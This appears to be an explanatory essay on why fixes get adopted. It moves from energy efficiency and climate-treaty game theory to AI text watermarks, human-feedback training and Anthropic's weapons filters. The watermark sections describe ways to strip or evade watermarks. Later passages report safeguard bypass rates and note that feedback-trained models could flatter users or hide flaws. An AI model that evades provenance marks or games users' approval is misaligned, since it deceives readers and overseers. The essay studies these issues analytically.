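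With these corrections, the average home almost breaks even. Raising the trial's central estimate of lifetime savings, $2,349, by 60% gives about $3,760, and cutting the cost by 15% brings it to about $3,900. The Department's own national evaluation similarly finds savings just below costs for the stimulus years, and savings of 1.4 times the cost in the years before. The Department's figures support the programme much more than they support the engineering model, which had predicted savings of more than twice the cost.

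In *Why Economists and Energy Efficiency Practitioners Need to Work Together* (2016), Nadel, who heads ACEEE, concedes that the audits overestimated savings but argues that the trial tested one of the most expensive kinds of programme. Saving a kilowatt-hour costs 14.2 cents in low-income programmes and 3.3 cents in other residential ones. This is a good reason not to extend the Michigan result to light bulbs and refrigerators, and Fowlie also told a newspaper that she would not feel comfortable generalizing from it. But the 3.3-cent figure may depend partly on the same kind of model as the audits did. Fowlie and colleagues cite an ACEEE survey which found that regulators in 81% of states with significant programmes use engineering predictions to measure savings. They also cite a study of a programme open to households of any income, in which homes saved only 29% of the gas the model had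 predicted.

Some of the missing savings may be recoverable through better installation. *Decomposing the Wedge between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2023) attributes up to 41% of the shortfall in Illinois to errors in the model, mainly about wall insulation. An earlier summary in the E2e Project's *Working Papers* attributes another 43% to uneven workmanship. Better predictions would only show that some jobs aren't worth doing.

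### Free riding in a ten-country game

Many measures cost their adopters money. They account for nearly 50 million tonnes of the avoidable methane, by the IEA's estimate, and for most deep cuts in carbon dioxide. The cost is enough to explain inaction, at least by a single country acting alone.

Suppose the ten identical countries in the earlier game face no trade restrictions, and a cut costs the country making it 5.5 instead of 4. Each cut still gives every country a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone gets 1 − 5.5 = −4.5, so none cuts. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 5.5 = 4.5.

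Some of the countries might form a coalition whose members cut only if cutting makes them better off as a group. If a coalition of *k* members cuts, each member gets *k* − 5.5 and each outsider gets *k*.

| Members | Each member gets if they cut | Each outsider gets if they cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 4.5 | (none) |

A coalition of six is stable. If one member leaves, the remaining five would each lose 0.5 by continuing to cut emissions, so they stop, and the country that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. No outsider wants to join, because it already gets 6 and would get only 1.5 as the seventh member. A coalition of seven is not stable, because the other six would keep cutting emissions if one member left, and that member would get 6 instead of 1.5.

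Each of the six members gains 0.5 and each of the four outsiders gains 6, so every country would prefer to be an outsider. The game doesn't determine which six would join, and real negotiations can stall on that question alone.

The outcome looks worse with more countries. If 200 countries face the same costs and benefits, the largest coalition that holds still has only six members, and only 3% of the possible cuts happen. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reports the same pattern in two more general models. Nobody can force a sovereign country to keep to a treaty, so a coalition holds only if staying is in each member's interest.

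Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, adds that a treaty can keep all 200 or so countries in only when the gains from cooperation are small. In the ten-country game, if a cut costs 9.5, cutting is worthwhile only if all ten countries take part. The deal collapses if any country leaves, but each gains only 0.5 from it. If a cut costs 2.5, each country could gain 7.5 from full cooperation, but the stable coalition shrinks to three. When cuts cost less, a few countries can more easily carry on without the others, which makes it more tempting to leave the cutting to them.

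The game is harsher than reality in some ways. Burning less coal also gives a country cleaner air, which reduces the net cost of its cut, and voters sometimes support climate policy for moral reasons. But the game fits the early history of climate agreements quite well. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recalls that a 1988 conference in Toronto called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target, but none did. By 2004 global emissions had risen by 32%.

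The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legal limits for industrialised countries, but the United States stayed out. Canada joined, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its limit. Russia took part because its limit was far above its emissions after its economy collapsed. Barrett argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require large cuts, all at once, and Kyoto did none of these.

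### Carbon prices and border charges

A carbon price makes emitters pay for each tonne they emit, through a tax or a market in permits. In the adoption condition, it is a penalty that a company avoids by cutting its emissions. At a carbon price of $21 a tonne, a company will adopt a measure that cuts emissions for $15 a tonne but not one that costs $60 a tonne.

Carbon prices covered just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2026, at an average of nearly $21 a tonne, according to the World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026). There were 87 such policies, and the average price had doubled in ten years. This is more than the ten-country game suggests countries would do if they acted separately. But the incentive is still weak, because the average price across all emissions, including the 71% not covered, is about $6 a tonne.

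A country that charges for carbon risks losing factories to countries that don't. The European Union has responded with a border charge, which took full effect in January 2026. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other products must pay for the emissions from making them at about the price European producers face, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The deduction gives other governments a reason to introduce their own carbon price, since they then keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. India and Viet Nam have both moved towards carbon pricing in the past year, though it is unclear how much the border charge influenced them.

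Barrett warned in 2008 that a border charge would stop production from moving abroad but would not solve the free-riding problem. The ten-country game suggests why. A country that stays out of an agreement saves 4.5, the cost of a cut minus its own share of the benefit. The charge applies only to goods that the country sells to members. If those goods are a tenth of its output and the charge costs it 0.55, it still gains 3.95 by staying out.

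### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a stronger penalty. Members of a "climate club" would agree on a carbon price and, according to the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on the goods' carbon content because it is meant to make staying out expensive, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. In the game, a tariff that costs an outsider 5 outweighs the 4.5 the outsider saves by not cutting emissions. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus found that without penalties only coalitions making minimal cuts were stable, while even small trade penalties could hold a large coalition together.

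A later paper, *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, compares the two approaches in an economic model. It finds that the best possible carbon border taxes deliver only 3.4% of the emission cuts that an ideal worldwide carbon price would. A climate club delivers 33% if the EU starts it alone and up to 68% if the United States and China start it too. The founders matter because a country's losses from a tariff depend on how much it sells to them. In the model, every other country joins, so the club never has to impose its tariffs.

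Real governments might not believe a threat of tariffs, because tariffs also hurt consumers in the countries that impose them. Barrett doubts that severe trade restrictions would be credible or seem legitimate. Such threats have worked in narrower disputes. When the United States broke world trade rules with tariffs on steel in 2002, the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect. But the trade rules authorised the EU's response, and most countries already valued their membership of the trade system. The G7 countries launched a Climate Club in 2022 without any tariffs on outsiders.

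Barrett would rather split the problem into separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each with enforcement that suits it. The EU plans a similarly narrow rule for methane, which from 2030 will require imported oil, gas and coal to stay below a limit on methane emissions per unit of energy. The IEA estimates that if the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and China bought only oil and gas produced with today's best methods, methane emissions would fall by more than 12 million tonnes a year, over twice the amount from their own oil and gas production.

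### Cheaper solar power and batteries

Solar power and batteries have spread largely because they became cheap. The cost of electricity from new solar farms and the price of lithium-ion battery packs have each fallen by roughly 90% since 2010. Solar panels have tended to become about 20% cheaper each time the total number ever made doubles, as manufacturers improve their methods and build larger factories. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11% of what it was (0.8<sup>10</sup>).

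Early solar panels were expensive and needed buyers. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, which created a large market, and Chinese manufacturers later expanded production with their government's support. German customers paid for much of this through their electricity bills, while buyers everywhere got the cheaper panels. Other countries were free riding on Germany's spending, but this helped the technology spread.

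In the ten-country game, if the cost of cutting emissions falls from 5.5 to 2.5, some countries still free ride and the stable coalition shrinks. Once the cost drops below 1, every country cuts for its own benefit and no treaty is necessary. In sunny places, a new solar farm is now often cheaper than a new coal plant, even without a carbon price. Replacing an existing coal plant is harder, because its owner has already paid for it and would save only fuel and running costs by closing it. Solar power also needs storage or backup at night, which is one reason falling battery prices matter so much. Low-carbon steel and cement have not become cheap in the same way, and their makers still depend on carbon prices, subsidies and border charges.

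## Watermarks in AI-written text

A watermark in AI-written text is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. A program that uses the secret rule behind the pattern can detect it, which indicates that the text probably came from a particular company's model. Watermarking shows only where a text came from and doesn't align the model or make it any less likely to give false or harmful answers. It is still a useful case because many of the reasons for not adopting it are public, whereas outsiders have to guess why most other fixes go unadopted. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built a working version but didn't release it, and many of its reasons later became known.

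### Counting green words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to come up. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to tilt the draw:

1. The program feeds the previous token into a secret rule, which sets a random number generator.
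2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half.
3. The program raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount and draws the next token as usual.

The split changes from one token to the next, so no word is always green. Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A human writer, who doesn't know the lists, will use green tokens about half the time. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, the number of standard deviations above chance is

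*z* = 2(*G* − *T*/2)/√*T*.

Without a watermark, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If it contains 130, *z* is 60/14.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text when *z* exceeded 4, which would happen for about three in 100,000 human-written texts. In their tests, watermarked texts of this length averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector identified 98.4% of them.

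Most of the texts the detector missed were predictable. With the setting used in those tests, the program multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. But after "Barack", the model is almost certain to write "Obama". If "Obama" is red and has a 99.9% chance, a green alternative's chance rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. This keeps the text sensible, but it also means code, formulas and quotations contain little of the pattern.

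Watermarking has little effect on response speed or user ratings. Google has marked text from its Gemini models since 2024 with SynthID-Text, which picks each token through a secret tournament among candidates. *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) cites a test on about 20 million live Gemini responses, in which the rate of thumbs-up ratings changed by 0.01% and responses took 0.57% longer.

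### The tool OpenAI held back

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had argued internally about a text watermark for roughly two years and had had the tool ready for about one. The extract in OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". Employees were torn between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users. Those who favoured release, including some who had helped build the tool, thought the objections were minor compared with the good it could do.

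OpenAI commissioned two surveys in April 2023, according to the newspaper's account, quoted by the software developer Willison (2024). In one, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

### A game between two companies

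The condition about the rival matters more than the percentage. Suppose two companies each earn 100 a year from their chatbots. If only one of them marks its text, 30% of its users move half of their use to the other, so the company that marks loses 15 and its rival gains 15. Suppose also that marking is worth 3 to the company that does it. It might, for example, help the company keep machine-written text out of its training data, a use that Kirchenbauer and colleagues mention. The company's payoffs are then:

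| | Rival marks | Rival doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company marks | 103 | 88 |
| Company doesn't mark | 115 | 100 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is 12 better off not marking. The rival faces the same choice, so neither marks and each gets 100, although each would get 103 if both marked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is harder to escape than the tipping problem that holds back DNSSEC, because here a company does best when it is the only one not marking. An agreement to mark would need a penalty to hold, and any penalty above 12 would be enough.

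The loss of 15 is an assumption. The survey figure doesn't measure how much less people would use ChatGPT, and people often don't do what they say in surveys. If the real loss were below 3, a company would mark its text even if its rival didn't. Google did so in 2024 without a law requiring it, which suggests the loss is small for some companies, perhaps because few users notice.

Willison adds that a determined cheat can switch to a model without a watermark. If only one company watermarks its text, teachers and readers therefore benefit less than the company's market share would suggest, because the people they most want to catch are the first to switch.

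### OpenAI's other reasons

OpenAI gave technical and social reasons for not releasing its text watermark in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The watermark was highly accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but it was much weaker against translation or rewording by another AI model. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then delete those characters from the output. In the green-list scheme, this defeats detection because each word's list depends on the special character before it, so the detector rebuilds the wrong lists once the characters are gone.

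OpenAI also expected that even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text. It worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. It chose to work first on watermarks for images and audio, which it considered riskier than text.

Rewording can remove a watermark, but this applies mainly to people who are trying to avoid detection. Hamamoto cites *Mark My Words*, a study in which an older OpenAI model removed even the best watermark more than 60% of the time by paraphrasing. *Mark My Words* also describes a student who wants to skip homework as unlikely to go to that much trouble.

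Detectors that guess from style tend to mistake non-native writers' own English for a machine's. A watermark detector doesn't have this bias, because it looks for a pattern that only the model's program adds. The harm to these writers that OpenAI described comes from readers who treat any help from AI as cheating. But without watermarks, a suspicious teacher may turn to a detector that guesses from style, which is worse for the same students.

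All these reasons favoured the same decision as the fear of losing users, so the 2024 record can't show which of them was decisive.

### What the EU required

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave companies until 2 December to mark output from systems already on the market (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

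Hamamoto explains that the law accepts any marking method, not just watermarks, if it is as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible. A more detailed voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, calls for marks on text longer than 200 tokens and for terms of service that forbid users to remove them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. xAI was not on the list in late September, but Article 50 still applies to it if it offers its Grok chatbot in the EU.

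California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer the public a free detection tool. It leaves out text, so it would not have had the same effect.

Anthropic chose to mark text from its new Claude models everywhere, including text that customers generate through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* presents this as part of the company's commitments under the code. InfoQ (2026) reports that the mark adds no delay and doesn't change prices.

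On 5 October OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, in the EU only. Developers elsewhere can turn it on for some models, but it is off by default. "We are not making text watermarking a global default at launch," the company said, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*.

The two-company game may explain why a company would mark its text only in the EU. Suppose a fifth of each company's business is there. A company that refuses to mark its text in the EU gains a fifth of 12, or 2.4 a year, and risks a fine of up to 3. If it expects the full fine, it will mark in the EU. Marking in the rest of the world would lose it 9.6 a year without avoiding any fine. If it thinks the chance of a fine is one in two, the expected fine drops to 1.5 and it won't mark in the EU either.

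Anthropic's choice doesn't fit these numbers. The company may expect to lose few customers, or it may find a single worldwide system simpler to run. Its decision is also a test of the 2023 survey, since for about two months Claude had a text watermark and ChatGPT did not. There seem to be no public figures on whether Claude lost users because of the watermark.

OpenAI's announcement helps explain its earlier delay. The company had not solved the problems it described in 2024. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still calls text watermarks "early technologies with significant limitations" and presents the launch as a response to the AI Act. The law seems to have influenced OpenAI's decision more than any technical advance did, although Anthropic's move in August had also left ChatGPT users with one fewer rival to switch to.

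### How often detection fails

OpenAI tested the textGrain watermark with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages. In psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI described the detection rates for mathematics as "substantially lower".

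Editing quickly lowers the detection rate. Hamamoto reports that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut it from about 92% to 66%, and Rijo reports a rate of 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. Replacing a word can damage the watermark beyond that word. In the green-list scheme, each token also determines the list for the next one, so if someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only 0.75², or 56%, of neighbouring pairs remain intact. SynthID-Text can make each choice depend on the previous four tokens, as in the tests in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), and then only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of five-token runs would remain intact.

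Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of which students copied from ChatGPT. At a detection rate of 92%, the detector flags 92 of the copied essays and 9 of the 900 honest ones, so 9% of the accusations are false. If the cheats change a quarter of the words first, the detector flags only 17 of their essays and the same 9 honest ones, so 35% of the accusations are false. The school could demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone, but it would then catch even fewer cheats.

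The school would also need a separate detector for each company's watermark. With five detectors, each wrongly flagging 1% of honest essays, about 44 of the 900 honest essays would be flagged at least once. The law requires interoperability for this reason, which a European Commission (2026) study interprets as finding a single way to detect every provider's mark. No common detector is in general use.

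A correctly detected watermark does not prove that someone had an AI write their work for them. Anthropic warns that text can carry Claude's mark because somebody used Claude to proofread or translate their own work.

### What was live in December 2026

By November Anthropic's watermark covered all its newest models and many older ones, but its published list still showed gaps in text marking for the older models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. As of 6 November, Hamamoto could not confirm that ChatGPT's watermark had reached any users, and there seems to be no public confirmation that it was live when the grace period ended on 2 December. xAI does not appear to have announced a text watermark for Grok.

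Outsiders can't easily check whether a model's text is watermarked. Desyatirikov used a published test to look for Claude's watermark without the secret key. The test prompts a model to write out a number and then name one of four fruits. Because the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, changing the number should change which fruit the model tends to name. In ten set-ups, the test never detected a watermark on a Claude model that Anthropic says has one.

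A redesigned test did find a shift in that model and none in two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But the watermarked model had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. After Anthropic extended its watermark to the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size, without any refusals. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, but it isn't proven, because an open model without a watermark had also shown a shift that large.

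Most customers can't tell whether a model's text is watermarked, so a company can expect little reward for adding a watermark. A regulator with access to the company's detector can check by having the model write a few hundred passages and counting how many the detector flags.

### Did the law make a weak fix compulsory?

According to the blogger mvidmar, Google was the only company with a text watermark in production before Article 50 applied. Within about two months of the August deadline, Anthropic had introduced one and OpenAI had promised one for ChatGPT, though so far only in the EU, where the law applies. Article 50 therefore got companies to take a step that the surveys suggested none would want to take alone.

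The benefit is much less certain. Researchers have shown that detectors can find watermarks in ordinary text, but nobody seems to have shown that watermarks reduce cheating or deception in practice, so text watermarking is barely a known fix by that standard. The Commission's study, published three months before the rules took effect, described existing techniques as promising, but with reservations. A draft of the code stated that "No single active marking technique suffices" and called for combining watermarks with other records. People who want to deceive can also run a freely downloadable model on their own computer, where nobody can make them keep the watermark on.

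So the law made a weak fix compulsory in practice, at least for companies with no better way to mark text. That can still be reasonable when the fix has few drawbacks. Watermarks hardly slow a model down, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. Watermarks could help a platform estimate how much of its content is machine-written, since that doesn't require classifying every passage correctly.

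False accusations would do more serious harm, and companies have limited that harm by restricting access to their detectors. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organisations, including educational ones, and OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case. A public detector would also let cheats keep editing until the watermark disappeared. But the restrictions mean that ordinary teachers still can't paste an essay into OpenAI's detector, even though teachers were asking most urgently for such a tool in 2024.

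## Safety techniques that AI companies did adopt

Training on human feedback became standard at the leading AI companies within a few years, though no law required it. Several companies also run filters that block requests for help with weapons, but these have spread less evenly. Fear of losing users helped keep OpenAI from releasing its text watermark. That fear matters much less for these two techniques, because training on human feedback attracts customers and a good filter rarely bothers them.

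### How training on human feedback works

In its first round of training, called pretraining, a language model learns only to continue text. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that does what the user asks:

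1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used their rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model answered some 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning program adjusted it so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

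If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. The reward model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose choices were not used in training. That is close to the limit, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

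### What InstructGPT gained and lost

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to a same-sized GPT-3 model's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining.

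However, scores fell on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." They recovered most of the loss by mixing the original training data into the new training. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on one test of common sense, but still trailed it on reading comprehension and translation. They also tried a simpler remedy, a heavier penalty for drifting from the model's starting point, but it made the answers less popular and never fully restored the reading scores.

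OpenAI's customers wanted a model that followed instructions, and few of them cared about reading-comprehension scores. In January 2022 the company made InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, the default for developers, and it trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year. Anyone who typed in a question, including rival companies, could see what the method did for the product. Human feedback therefore avoided a problem that makes secure software hard to sell, which is that buyers can't observe its quality. Companies have since replaced many of the human judgements with those of other AI models, but they still train on preferences.

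### Is the alignment tax negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on an online forum for alignment researchers, argues that some alignment techniques make a model more capable, so a company loses by leaving them out. Its main example is training on human feedback. All the major AI companies use it, including some that seem to care little about alignment, because their models would be uncompetitive without it. The essay also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that this training improved large models and reduced performance only in those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

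If more techniques like human feedback exist, nobody needs to force companies to adopt them. The essay therefore recommends looking for them, though it calls the idea speculative and says human feedback probably won't be enough for much more advanced systems.

A commenter objected that the sign of the tax depends on the comparison. Suppose a pretrained model is worth 20 to its customers, training it to be helpful raises that to 100, and also training it to refuse dangerous requests lowers it to 98. The full training then has a tax of −78 compared with the pretrained model, but a tax of 2 compared with a model trained only to be helpful. A company deciding whether to add the refusals would make the second comparison. "Helpful-only" models do exist, and Anthropic has used one to write training examples for its filters.

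Another commenter pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average and still leave a dangerous advanced AI easier to build than a safe one. The writers accepted this distinction in their reply.

The argument's main weakness is that what pleases users may not be what matters for safety. InstructGPT followed most harmful instructions, and when asked for offensive text, it produced more offensive text than GPT-3 did. It was less offensive than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Following instructions better improved the product but also made it easier to misuse. Ouyang and colleagues add that a business customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

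Even users' approval can be a poor guide to how well a model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people excessively, and explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Users noticed that fault and complained, but they would have more trouble noticing a hidden flaw in a long program that appears to work. A model trained on their approval could learn to leave such flaws in. The success of human feedback therefore shows that companies will adopt an alignment technique that customers like, but it is much weaker evidence that they will adopt one whose benefits customers can't see.

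### Anthropic's filters

AI companies now train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people still find ways around the refusals. Anthropic added separate filters that check for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how these filters are based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. An AI model writes sample conversations for each item on the list, and the filters learn from these. To cover a new danger, staff can extend the list and generate new samples.

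In the first version, one filter checked the user's request. A second checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through. The system refused over 95% of a set of attempts to get around the safeguards, up from 14%.

Sharma and colleagues required their system to be robust while adding few refusals and little computation. An early prototype refused far too many legitimate requests. The improved version raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

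Anthropic began using filters of this kind to protect a model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It didn't have the much cheaper version until months later, so low cost can't be the whole explanation. The company had publicly committed to adding protections as its models became more dangerous, and Sharma and colleagues worked under that commitment. As with the substitutes for CFCs, the prospect of having to use the technique seems to have encouraged research that made it cheaper.

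### How the filters became cheaper

The 2026 version uses two stages. A check that uses very little compute screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate filter, which reads the request and the answer together. Because the first stage doesn't block conversations itself, it can flag harmless ones fairly often without disrupting users.

Suppose the accurate filter costs 1 per conversation. In an intermediate design, the first stage was a smaller filter that cost about a third as much and passed on roughly 10% of conversations. The average cost was

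1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

The final design replaces the smaller filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that such probes add almost no computation and perform about as well as a separate filter 2% of the main model's size. Because the first stage uses so little computation and sends 5.5% of conversations to the second, average computation drops to about 0.055, an eighth of the intermediate design's.

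Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four systems:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure of a 40-fold saving compares the final system with the design in the second row, which was more expensive than the one Anthropic started from. Compared with that original design, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost at roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7%, or about a 24-fold saving. The percentage would probably be higher for a small model, because the model would cost less to run than Opus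 but the second-stage filter would cost about the same.

The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. The new system's rate of 0.05% is 87% below the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but only about a third below the older design's rate in the table, and slightly above the rates of the two intermediate designs. Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate over one month, while the new system ran alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

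If a company spends $1 billion a year on computing answers, the first version of the filter would cost it $237 million and the new one about $10 million. Suppose the filter is worth $50 million a year to the company because it makes a disaster, a lawsuit or a new law less likely. The company would reject the first version and adopt the second, although the benefit to everyone else is the same. These figures leave out any delay to the model's release, which can cost a company more than the computing.

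Refusing one request in 2,000 will drive away few customers, but the refusals aren't spread evenly among them. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. If 1% of requests came from biologists and all the mistaken refusals fell on them, they would have 5% of their requests refused. A company that sells mainly to laboratories would therefore mistakenly refuse a much larger share of its customers' requests than one in 2,000.

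The cheapest system also did best in security testing, but that result is less certain than the savings. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system is probably at least as strong as the old one and costs a small fraction as much, which makes it the better choice.

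### Uneven safeguards across companies

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to Anthropic's, with a lightweight filter that recognises sensitive topics, followed by a check that uses more computing power. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes a wider move towards combining safeguards in training, at release and afterwards. But there seems to be no public record of which companies use filters on their models and how well each filter works.

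The best available comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies using evidence up to 3 June. Its "current harms" grade covers safety tests, privacy, watermarks, military use, and protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Its "safety frameworks" grade covers companies' published plans for managing severe risks.

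| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | D− |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The grades suggest large differences between companies, but they can't show which safeguards each company uses. xAI, for example, said in 2025 that its Grok 4 model had filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons, but the company still received a failing grade. The experts relied mainly on what companies publish, so a secretive company may do more than its grade implies. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. The institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's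 own call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

Even leading companies' safeguards often fail against persistent attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.5, so *p* is about 6.7% and the safeguards stop about 93% of single attempts. The index's experts counted Anthropic's filters among the industry's constructive efforts to deal with extreme risks, but judged these efforts "entirely inadequate" overall.

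Safeguards are much rarer among specialised scientific tools. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report's next edition, notes that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any. Many of these tools may pose little danger, but 23% of the best-performing ones had a high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open-source.

### Can open models keep their safeguards?

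Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the filter, just as they can run it without a watermark. Refusal training is built into the weights, but users can retrain the model to remove it, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Ouyang and colleagues recognized this problem in 2022, noting that a company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor its use and cut off people who misuse it.

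Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in 2026. When British and American government institutes tested it, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would learn less about them. Users can't simply switch off this kind of safeguard.

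This lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot wanted that score to fall, but the same skill helps people who test their own systems for weaknesses. Ordinary coding doesn't seem to have suffered much. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. However, Constantin gives no coding score for the version without the cuts, so the full loss in performance is unknown.

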